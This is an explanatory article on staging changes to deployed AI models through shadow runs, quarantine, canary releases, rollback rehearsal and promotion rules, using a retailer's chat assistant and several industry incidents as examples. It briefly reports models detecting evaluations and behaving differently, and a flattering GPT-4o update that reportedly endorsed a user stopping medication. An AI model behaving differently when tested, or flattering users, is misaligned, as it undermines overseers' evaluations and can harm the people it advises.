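# Staging changes to AI models: shadow runs, quarantine and canary release before full deployment

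## What it means to stage a change to an AI model

Staging a change means running a new version of a system with limits on its effects, and watching how it behaves, before deciding whether it should replace the current version. Companies that run AI models do this because real users send requests that laboratory tests don't cover, and switching everyone to a new model at once exposes them all to any fault in it. The problem is older than AI. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on keeping large services running, starts from the premise that test environments never match the live system exactly, so some defects will get past testing.

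Suppose a retailer runs a chat assistant for customers' questions and wants to replace its language model with a newer one. The current model is the incumbent, the newer model is the candidate, and the swap is the change. A change can also be to a default setting, a tool, a rule for blocking requests, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation), or the serving code, which runs the model and returns its answers. Any of these changes can alter what the assistant does, and can go through the same stages as a new model.

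### One change, from offline tests to promotion

Two questions tell the stages apart: who or what receives the candidate's output, and what can the company still undo?

The retailer begins with offline tests. Engineers put a fixed set of questions to the candidate on the company's own machines, and only they and their scoring programs read the answers, so there is nothing outside the company to undo. Before going further, the retailer writes down its constraints, the limits whose violation blocks or reverses the change. One constraint might be that at most one answer in 500 promises a refund that the shop's policy rules out. No team can read every answer, so the retailer counts violations mostly with a grader, a model or program that labels whether each output violates a constraint. One weakness of offline tests is that capable models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently,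 which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In shadow mode, each customer's message goes to both the incumbent model and the candidate. The customer receives the incumbent's answer, while the candidate's answer is only logged, so nobody receives it and nothing acts on it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes shadow mode for high-risk uses on clinical and research platforms, as a way to assess accuracy and safety without risk to patients. The retailer could also run the candidate on last week's stored messages. This is called replay, a form of shadow mode that needs no live connection. The retailer can end either kind of run at any moment without having to undo anything, but it must protect the customers' messages in the log.

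This is harder when the assistant can use tools. If it can issue refunds, the candidate's refund calls must not reach the real payment service, so a tool simulator (a model or program) answers them instead. Ordinary software carries the same risk, and Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system could result in real charges to customers' cards.

Quarantine is the first stage in which people use the candidate. The retailer might give it to thirty employees, or run it in an isolated environment with restricted permissions. People read its answers and act on them, and switching the candidate off does not undo their actions. But the retailer knows who they are and can ask them what happened.

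The next stage is the canary, in which the candidate serves a small share of real traffic while the incumbent serves the rest. For a prompt change, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests exposing 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24 to 48 hours. A fixed wait like this before exposure may increase is called a soak period. If the candidate breaks a constraint, the retailer rolls back, returning traffic to the incumbent. Rollback changes where the next message goes but does not undo what customers have already read or done. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a synthesis of work on how AI changes software development, treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback, because a model can depend on search indexes and data transformations that changed along with it.

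Promotion is the decision to make the candidate the new incumbent, and the act of doing so. A candidate can receive all the traffic before it is promoted. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for models that a company retrains as the world drifts away from the training data. The new model takes a fifth of the traffic at first and then all of it, while the old model stays loaded and the system scores its predictions in shadow. The new model becomes the incumbent only after a final comparison.

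| Stage | What it exposes | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nothing outside the company | Answers to questions that somebody chose beforehand |
| Shadow mode, including replay | No customer to the answers, though the log holds customers' messages | Answers to real messages, response times, running costs |
| Quarantine | A few known people, or an isolated environment | Whole conversations with the candidate, and what users do with its answers |
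| Canary | A small share of customers | Customers' reactions, next to reactions to the incumbent in the same hours |
| Promotion | Everyone | Rare faults, and effects that appear only at full scale |

Teams skip stages and reorder them. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, Bista (2026) puts simulator tests and replay before live shadow mode, and a canary after it. Full deployment follows only once the team has tested its rollback and monitoring. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) also usually puts shadow mode before production, but allows a direct switch to production afterwards. Custom also partly determines where quarantine ends and a canary begins. *Canary Release* (2014), a short description of the software technique, counts a release to a company's own employees as one way to begin a canary.

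### Where the practice comes from

Web companies developed most of these methods to test whether their servers could handle the load. In 2008 Facebook was preparing to give 70 million users a chat feature practically overnight. Ordinary Facebook pages began to connect to the chat servers, look up which friends were online and simulate sending messages, without displaying anything on the screen (Facebook, 2008). The engineers called this a "dark launch". According to slides by Facebook's engineers, on the site of ProcessOne (2025), testing began in February 2008 and the servers held up. The dark launch measured only load, so the quality of the simulated messages didn't matter.

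The parallel run is a closer predecessor of shadow mode, and *Dark Launching* (2020) describes it as another use of the same technique. A team that has rewritten a feature runs the old code and the new code on the same request, compares the results, and returns only one of them to the user. Traffic mirroring copies requests at the network level. In Istio, a tool that routes requests between the parts of a large application, an operator can send all live traffic to version 1 and a copy of some or all of it to version 2. Istio discards version 2's responses, which is fine for a load test, but a team evaluating a language model has to store the responses in order to judge them.

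Mirroring has a weakness in systems that store data from past requests. Google, which calls the technique "teeing", gives the example of two versions that share a cache (a store of recent results). The original request fills the cache, and the new version then answers the copied request from it, so it looks faster than it is.

Keeping two parallel environments helps with another problem, which is how to switch versions. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010) describes a team that keeps two production environments as nearly identical as it can. Blue serves the users while the team does its final testing in green. Then a router sends all requests to green, and if something goes wrong, it sends them back to blue. (Google uses the colours the other way round, with green as the live one.) Switching back is quick, but the team still has to sort out any transactions that green handled in the meantime. Moving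 all users at once also makes it harder to compare the two versions. If the switch happens on a Monday, for example, the team can only compare the new version on Monday with the old version on Sunday, and customers behave differently on those days.

A canary keeps both versions running side by side. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them before it affected people. By Google's definition, canarying means putting a change live in only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating how it does there. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary and the rest is the control. A small calculation in the chapter shows both why this helps and how it can mislead. If a faulty version fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the failure rate across the whole service is

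0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1%, where a full release would have failed 20%. But a team that watches only the overall rate may take that 1% for ordinary noise. It has to record errors separately for each version, and then the 20% is plain to see.

These terms are now used more loosely. Microsoft's training page *Understand dark launching* applies "dark launching" mainly to releasing a feature to a small set of users who are unaware of the test. Those users receive the output, so this is a canary release by the definitions above. In its older, narrower sense, "staging" is the environment where a team does its last tests before release. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) uses "model staging" more broadly, for everything that prepares a trained model for real use, including shadow deployment and A/B tests. Because usage varies, it is safer to classify a company's release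 by who received the output than by the company's label.

### Why a language model is harder to stage than a web server

Google's two main measures for its example web service are the response code that the server attaches to each reply and the time the reply takes. Both are easy to collect, and when they worsen, users usually suffer. Neither would reveal that a chat assistant had invented a returns policy, because the invented answer would arrive on time with a code that means success.

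Somebody or something therefore has to judge the content. This is laborious and also difficult in principle because, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out, a learned component has no complete specification, and for most inputs nobody has written down the correct output. Language models can serve as graders, but they have biases that a team must check before it trusts their counts. A grader's mistakes can be as frequent as the violations it is supposed to count, whereas errors in a web server's response codes are rare enough to ignore.

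A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next, partly by design. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random, a step called sampling. An operator can make the software always take the most probable token by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero. Even then, the same request can produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the server.

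Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. In exact mathematics the order would make no difference, but computers round after every step:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Operators can reduce this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with a deterministic mode, built on calculation routines that give the same result at any batch size.

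For the retailer, a single message on which the incumbent and the candidate differ is weak evidence, since the incumbent might also answer differently if it were run twice on that message. Comparing violation rates over many messages is more useful. Load can also affect the comparison, because a candidate on lightly used machines, as in a small canary, may run in smaller batches than it will after promotion.

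Finally, a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It also depends on the prompt, and an edit that looks like a plain improvement can help with one task and hurt another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* describes additions to a prompt that moved strict formatting, citation use and instruction following in different directions. The machines that run the model also affect its behaviour. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models received degraded answers, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ (2025) summarises them as requests that went to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration on servers with one type of AI chip, and a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Anthropic served Claude on three hardware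 platforms, and the symptoms differed between them.

So the retailer has to stage the combination of weights, prompt, settings and servers that customers will get. A shadow run with a draft prompt on spare machines of another type tests a different system.

### Shadow mode and the A/B test

Suppose a customer asks during a shadow run whether an opened kettle can be returned. The incumbent tells the customer that it can, while the candidate's answer, which is only logged, is that it can't. A grader can check both answers against the returns policy, and after ten thousand such pairs the retailer has a fair idea of whether the candidate would have answered correctly. But the log can't show whether a refusal would have led to a complaint, a lost sale or no reaction, because the customer saw only the incumbent's answer.

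In an A/B test, the retailer randomly assigns each customer to one of the two versions, gives them that version's output, and compares the complaints, returns and repeat orders that follow. Bista makes the same distinction, calling shadow mode passive and A/B testing active. In the textbook's sample code, the production controller and the new one each propose an action, but only the production controller's action takes effect. A separate safety model predicts the risk of both actions, so the log records the difference between two predictions. If the safety model misjudges a kind of action that only the new controller proposes, shadow mode will not reveal the error. An A/B test would, but the action would have to affect someone first. For that reason, Bista recommends starting with shadow mode in most safety-critical networks and running live tests only after the team has bounded the risk.

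A canary also gives real output to real people, and the sources disagree about how far it differs from an A/B test. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". *Canary Release* advises keeping the two apart, since a canary looks for faults and should finish in minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test examines a hypothesis about which version works better and can need days of data. Both use a router and two groups. Duration is a less reliable way to distinguish them for language models, because a fault in the content of answers can take as long to establish as a difference in sales. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* proposes 24 to 48 hours for a prompt canary, which is already long by the standards of a software canary.

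*Dark Launching* recommends a hidden run for a feature that adds to something users already do, and a canary for anything that depends on a user's choice. A chat assistant fits both cases. The retailer can judge the candidate's reply to a customer's opening message in shadow. From the second message on, however, the customer is responding to the incumbent's replies rather than the candidate's.

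## Making the change reversible before testing it

People first act on the candidate's answers during quarantine. Before then, the retailer needs to have an exact record of the version it would return to and to have practised restoring it.

### The release record

A release record lists everything that determines how the assistant behaves, under one version number. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides the configuration of an agent (a model that can use tools) into the model, the prompt, the stored memory, the tools, the code that chooses the next step, and constraints such as permissions. It recommends recording a hash of both the candidate and the incumbent. A hash is a short code computed from a set of files, and it changes if even one character in them changes. If the version that passed the tests has the same hash as the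 version that customers receive, the retailer has shipped what it tested. After a rollback, a matching hash confirms that the retailer has restored the earlier version.

A hash covers only the files that go into it, so the list has to be long.

| Part | What to fix in the record | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, with its hash | A supplier updates a model and keeps its name |
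| System prompt | The full text, and the model it was written for | A line written for one model also reaches another |
| Default settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits, feature flags | Most users never change a default |
| History and caches | What the software keeps, summarises or clears, and when | Long conversations lose information that short ones keep |
| Retrieval index | A dated copy of the documents the model can search | A new returns policy arrives in the middle of a test |
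| Tools | Versions, descriptions and permissions | A tool gains a new option |
| Serving code and hardware | The build, compiler settings and type of chip | Test machines differ from customers' machines |

A model's weights can change while its product name stays the same. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and on 29 October replaced it with a version of the same name that gives shorter answers. The newer version makes more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). A retailer that rents its model can't compute a hash of the weights, but it can request a dated version if the supplier offers one, and ask the model the same few hundred questions every day to detect changes.

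Reconstructing a missing record is slow. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the code on or off) to reduce the number of possible causes. It also compared the raw tokens that different versions of its software had sent to the model over several months, and found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, which it judged harmless. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team took it out of service.

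The investigation still missed a fault. According to the developer John Zachary Fitch, release builds of Codex had since 1 October been removing settings that other programs use to find their software libraries, which could make those programs extremely slow. OpenAI fixed this on 9 January 2026, after Fitch reported the cause. The fault existed only in release builds, so a developer running an ordinary test build would not have seen it.

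The record should also explain why any odd-looking code is there. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes made its software drop the most probable token. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, which then reached users. Restoring only part of an old configuration can expose a hidden fault in the same way.

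### The Claude Code case of 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing and editing software with a Claude model. For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much less delay on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. When users complained, the company made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. It restored the old default on 7 April.

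The change of 26 March applied to sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The servers also cache a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next message cheaper. They delete it after a period of inactivity, so resuming a long session was expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives an extreme example from a member of the Claude Code team, a conversation of 900,000 tokens that the servers would have to process again from the start.

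Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model kept editing files with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated clearing also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

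This change had passed code reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They took more than a week to find the cause.

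Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are normal for some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite made of short, fresh sessions would miss most of that work.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a new model that tends to be wordy, along with a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It published no margin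 of error, so the drop is modest evidence, but removing a line of text was easy. Releasing the instruction on the same day as a new model had made complaints harder to interpret, since users could not tell which was responsible.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like random deterioration. InfoQ also reports that Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although the postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit. One Reddit user said the length instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. A public record of prompt versions would have shown whether this was true.

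Many of Anthropic's staff had been using a build meant for testing new features. Anthropic now wants more of them to use the exact build that customers get, as OpenAI required all its employees to do during the Codex investigation. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt, and to add soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make a model less intelligent.

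### What a rollback restores and what it leaves behind

Anthropic could completely restore its default setting and its prompt, but it could not undo the code that people had accepted from a forgetful model. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a single agent. The software can always roll back the agent's context, meaning the text it has read and written so far, by cutting off the end. It can roll back changes to the outside world only in part, depending on what the agent did.

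The retailer can easily restore its old configuration, and it can correct an altered order if it logged the old values. But it can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Google withdrew an image generator from Google Earth a day after launch, but users had already shared pictures that appeared to break the company's rules, according to The Indian Express' *Google rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations*. Advice can also affect users after the model version that gave it is withdrawn. Before OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, one user had described ChatGPT supporting a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae.

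A behaviour can also survive a rollback through training. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded in training for metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. That model had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data included many examples that mentioned goblins.

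OpenAI traces the goblins, which are harmless, to material from its own training runs rather than to customers' conversations. But a company that trains on its logs could preserve a rejected candidate's habits in the same way. The retailer can guard against this by marking every logged answer with its release number and keeping the candidate's answers out of training data until the candidate is promoted.

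It also helps to sort actions before the candidate can take them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for any that are non-compensable. Moving a delivery date is usually compensable. A refund is partially compensable because the customer may have spent the money. A sent email is non-compensable.

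### Compensating actions

A compensating action counteracts an earlier action that can't simply be erased, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. The idea comes from databases, where a "saga" splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but fails to book a car, so the customer has paid for a trip that can't go ahead.

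Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it uses the log to run the compensating action for each completed step, starting with the steps that depend on others. To run a compensating action, the software needs the action's inputs as well as its name. For example, to cancel the flight, it must find the confirmation reference in the airline's earlier reply.

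Perera and colleagues found that, on complex problems in two benchmarks, their method was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and token use than recovery methods in which a language model plans the repair. Those tests cover tool calls that fail while the agent is still working. A bad release is harder to repair, because every call may have succeeded and the retailer may discover the mistake days later.

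When the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it would be wrong for a tool that sends email. The retailer would do better to treat any tool without a known compensating action as irreversible until somebody has checked that it only reads data.

To compensate for a bad release, the retailer also has to find everything the release did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking each outside effect to the record that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism. If every refund in the log carries a release number, the retailer can list the candidate's refunds with one query. It must then check what has happened since,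 because if an employee has corrected an order that the candidate altered, restoring the original values would erase the correction.

Compensation often gives people something other than what they lost. On 23 April Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which returned some of the allowance that the caching bug had used up but not the hours people had spent on poor code.

### Rehearsing the rollback

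Amazon's engineers test whether they can reverse each change before they release it. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how they send simulated traffic to a test environment that resembles production. They install the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then reinstall the old version in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. In the first stage, the two versions have to work side by side. Amazon once had a test environment with only one server for each service, and another time updated all its test servers simultaneously. In both cases the versions never ran together, so the tests could not catch errors that later appeared in production.

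**Stored state.** The most common obstacle to a rollback at Amazon is a change in the format of data that programs store or exchange. If the retailer's candidate stores notes about customers in a new format, the incumbent can't read them after a rollback. Amazon avoids this problem by splitting the change into two releases. After the first, every server can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, usually a few days later, makes the servers write the new one. The team can reverse either release alone but not both, so the wait gives it time to notice a reason to go back. The candidate may also write false notes that the incumbent can read, so the retailer should copy the assistant's memory before the candidate starts writing to it.

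The incumbent must be able to take back all the traffic at the busiest hour, so it should keep enough machines to do so even as the candidate's share grows. Google points out that keeping two complete environments uses twice the resources of an ordinary release. But if peak traffic needs 100 machines and the incumbent has kept only 60, a rollback at that hour would overload it. The rollback rehearsal should therefore send the incumbent a full peak load.

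When the retailer rolls back, some customers will be in the middle of a conversation with the candidate. If the incumbent takes over, it has to continue from replies that another model wrote. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the result with the second model's performance when it had written the whole conversation itself. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The change was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 pairings, where chance alone would produce about four. They recommend logging which model wrote each turn and replaying old conversations through the model that may take over. The retailer could use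 conversations from quarantine for the replay.

When another model takes over a long task, it may be better to start again than to continue. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, interrupted coding agents and gave their work to another model. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 69.2% of the tasks with the full history and 72.4% with only the edited files. It solved 79.2% when it did the whole task itself. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting cost an average of $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full history. When Haiku took over from Opus, the history helped, and Haiku solved 65.6% of the tasks with it and 60.9% without it.

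Neither study tested a faulty release, but a history full of mistakes probably resembles Haiku's more than Opus's. The retailer could reasonably give the incumbent the customer's messages and a list of completed tool calls, but not the candidate's replies. Without the list, the incumbent might issue a second refund. The rollback must also move existing conversations. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first, so some users kept reaching the wrong machines.

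Lonkar asks for explicit rules on when to stop and who has the authority to do so. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends starting a rollback automatically when predefined conditions are met. That suits error codes and response times. For faults in the content of answers, the retailer can also let the engineer on duty roll back alone but require a second person's approval to resume.

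Sometimes an outside party forces a company to switch models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, but older models stayed available. A script that Willison (2026) was running got a normal answer from Fable 5 at 6:57 pm and an error a minute later. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, but the request was not redirected there. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A retailer whose assistant ran on Fable 5, with no second model ready, would have had to go without the assistant for almost three weeks or switch to an untested model.

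The rehearsal should measure the time from the decision to roll back until every customer is back on the incumbent model, because a repair can take days to reach everyone. Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing fault on 4 September 2025, but the rollout took until 16 September on its own platform and until 18 September on Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Estimating the harm before a rollback

With a measured reversal time, the retailer can estimate how many violations a bad candidate would cause:

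violations = exposure share × requests per hour × violation rate × hours to detect and revert.

Suppose the assistant answers 2,000 messages an hour, and the candidate wrongly promises a refund in 2% of its answers, ten times the limit of one in 500. If the candidate has 5% of the traffic and the retailer needs six hours to notice and revert, the result is

0.05 × 2,000 × 0.02 × 6 = 12 wrong promises.

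A full release would have produced 240 in the same time.

This comparison assumes that detection takes equally long in both cases, as Google does in its calculation. That holds if the retailer learns of faults from a daily review, but not if an alarm depends on the number of violations. Suppose the retailer rolls back at the tenth violation that its grader flags, and the grader catches half of them. On average, 20 violations will then occur before the alarm at any level of exposure, over ten hours in the canary or half an hour in a full release. The canary reduces only the violations that occur after the alarm, while the retailer is reverting the change. If reverting takes an hour, the canary adds 2 more violations and the full release 40, for totals of 22 and 60.

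Exposure also changes over time, sometimes by accident. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, so harm was accumulating 20 times as fast. In a planned release, the retailer can add up the stages. With 24 hours at 1% of traffic, 24 hours at 5% and 6 hours at 25%, a fault that goes unnoticed until the end causes

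2,000 × 0.02 × (0.01 × 24 + 0.05 × 24 + 0.25 × 6) ≈ 118 wrong promises,

and about half of them fall in the last six hours.

The retailer needs a separate estimate for each constraint, because a wrong promise and a leaked address are not comparable. Suppose the candidate reveals another customer's address once in 100,000 answers. A six-hour canary at 5% gives 600 answers, so the expected number of leaks is 0.006. The canary will almost certainly pass, and after promotion the assistant will leak an address about once every 50 hours.

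## Writing the promotion rule and working out how much traffic it needs

A short canary can easily miss a rare leak. Before collecting any data, the retailer should therefore write down how many violations of each kind it will tolerate and work out how many answers it needs to tell an acceptable candidate from an unacceptable one. This promotion rule settles in advance what the team will do about each possible result.

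### From aims to constraints

"Handle refunds correctly" is an aim, and it becomes a constraint once it is specific enough that two people with the same log would agree on whether the candidate met it. The retailer's limit of one wrong refund promise in 500 answers is absolute, since it applies regardless of how the incumbent performs. Converting such a limit into a daily count helps to check whether it is acceptable. The assistant answers 48,000 messages a day, so the limit permits 96 wrong promises a day. If that seems too high, the retailer should lower the limit before anyone knows how the candidate did.

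For other aims, nobody can name a sensible absolute threshold. The retailer may not know what share of customers' problems an assistant ought to solve, but it knows the incumbent's share and can limit how far the candidate may fall below it. Lonkar requires the candidate to beat the incumbent by a meaningful, prespecified amount on at least one main objective, and to lose no more than a set margin on each capability the team wants to protect. Tool permissions, data access and required approvals are separate conditions, and a high score can't make up for failing one of them.

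The retailer's rule might include these lines:

| Aim | Promote only if | Reject or roll back if |
|---|---|---|
| Refund promises follow the policy | Even the highest plausible violation rate is below 1 in 500 | Even the lowest plausible rate is above 1 in 500 |
| The assistant solves as many problems as now | The share solved is at most 1 percentage point lower, after allowing for chance | The share is more than 1 point lower, after allowing for chance |
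| Spanish speakers get the same service | Both conditions above hold for messages in Spanish | Either limit fails for messages in Spanish |
| Addresses stay private | No leak appears in 300,000 shadow answers | One confirmed leak appears at any stage |

A result that meets neither condition is inconclusive. Under Lonkar's rule, the incumbent stays, as it does after a rejection, but the log records the two outcomes separately. A rejected candidate needs repair, whereas an inconclusive one may only need a larger sample. The team may extend the test only if the plan provided for it, because a team free to extend at will could keep sampling until the candidate passed by chance.

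Limits relative to the incumbent let small losses accumulate. If each update may lose up to one percentage point against its predecessor, ten updates in a row can lose ten points without breaking the rule. Lonkar therefore compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference requires a separate test with its own margin, which adds to the total possible loss. If the retailer allows each candidate a loss of one point and has replaced the reference twice with margins of half a point each, the newest version can be at most two points below the original.

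Limits for separate groups take longer to check. If 5% of messages are in Spanish, the retailer must wait 20 times longer to collect a given number of Spanish answers than to collect that many overall. Requiring a pass in every group also blocks good candidates. If the results are independent, a candidate with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups passes all ten only 11% of the time. The retailer can choose the few groups where a fault would do the most harm, and collect enough answers for each that a good candidate rarely fails by chance.

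Writing the rule first also makes later changes to it visible. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the method of scoring them before they looked at the model's behaviour in use. After looking, they found an error in the forecasts from a rival method, and correcting it raised the p-value of their comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the methods were equally good.) The corrected p-value is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they no longer call the test confirmatory, because they had seen the outcomes when they made the correction.

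### Two published promotion rules

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) proposes a "contract" for changes to the programs that run a model. Each clause specifies a measurement, a limit, a severity level, and the slices of traffic on which the limit applies, such as long prompts or medical questions. Hard clauses must hold on every slice, while soft clauses may fail on a stated fraction of the inputs in each. When a clause fails at level 1, the system only logs the failure. At level 2, it blocks promotion or sends the affected slice to a safer configuration, and at level 3 it returns traffic to the reference version. Some clauses limit response time and memory, because a candidate could otherwise meet the numerical limits by running very slowly. Candidates go through offline tests, shadow traffic and a canary before full promotion.

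To test the contract, Wu and Xu ran the same weights of one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in seven configurations that differed in software, numerical precision or batch size. They compared each with a high-precision reference on 500 questions. One configuration passed every clause, another failed only on response time, and two failed at level 3. The other three stayed under the 15% limit across all 500 questions, with 9% to 11% of prompts shifting by more than the set amount. They failed at level 2 because 27% to 34% shifted that much among the 62 prompts where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens. The experiment covered only the first token of each answer. It used no live traffic, so the contract's shadow and canary stages remain untested.

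Under Lonkar's rule, an update passes through four states. It becomes a *candidate* when the team freezes the proposed change, and *audit-passed* if it meets all the conditions on fresh data. It then enters a *canary* with limited traffic and permissions, and becomes *committed* if it meets the canary's criteria, which the team fixed beforehand.

The two rules treat chance differently. Wu and Xu compare the observed figure directly with the limit. One of their configurations exceeded the limit on 12 of 79 long prompts, or 15.2%, so a single prompt decided whether that slice passed, although the configuration would have failed anyway on the undecided prompts. Lonkar requires the whole plausible range to clear the limit, which guards against such accidents but needs far more data. The contract has a response between promotion and full rollback, which Lonkar's four states lack. The retailer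 could use the contract's severity levels and apply Lonkar's allowance for chance to each clause.

Lonkar tested the statistical part of the rule by simulation, without a real agent. Each condition had 3,000 campaigns of ten updates, and each update was equally likely to be good or harmful. Good updates raised the score by 0.25, harmful ones lowered it by 0.10, and the rule required a gain of at least 0.05. When the grader overrated updates by 0.25, a harmful one appeared to gain 0.15, so a rule that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar's rule accepted no harmful updates, because it first estimates the grader's error on a separate sample, using a more reliable scoring method such as human review, and subtracts it.

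This protection requires large samples, and the error measured in the separate sample must reflect the real error. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, and it needed 20,000 to accept all of them. In a further test, the separate sample showed an error of only 0.05 when the real error was 0.25, and the rule accepted a harmful update in every campaign. The retailer would make the same mistake if it checked its grader on easy messages and then used it on hard ones.

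### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a maker of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve its promotion rule in advance. Normally, a significant change to a device can require a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises the modifications as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current guidance for devices with AI software is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

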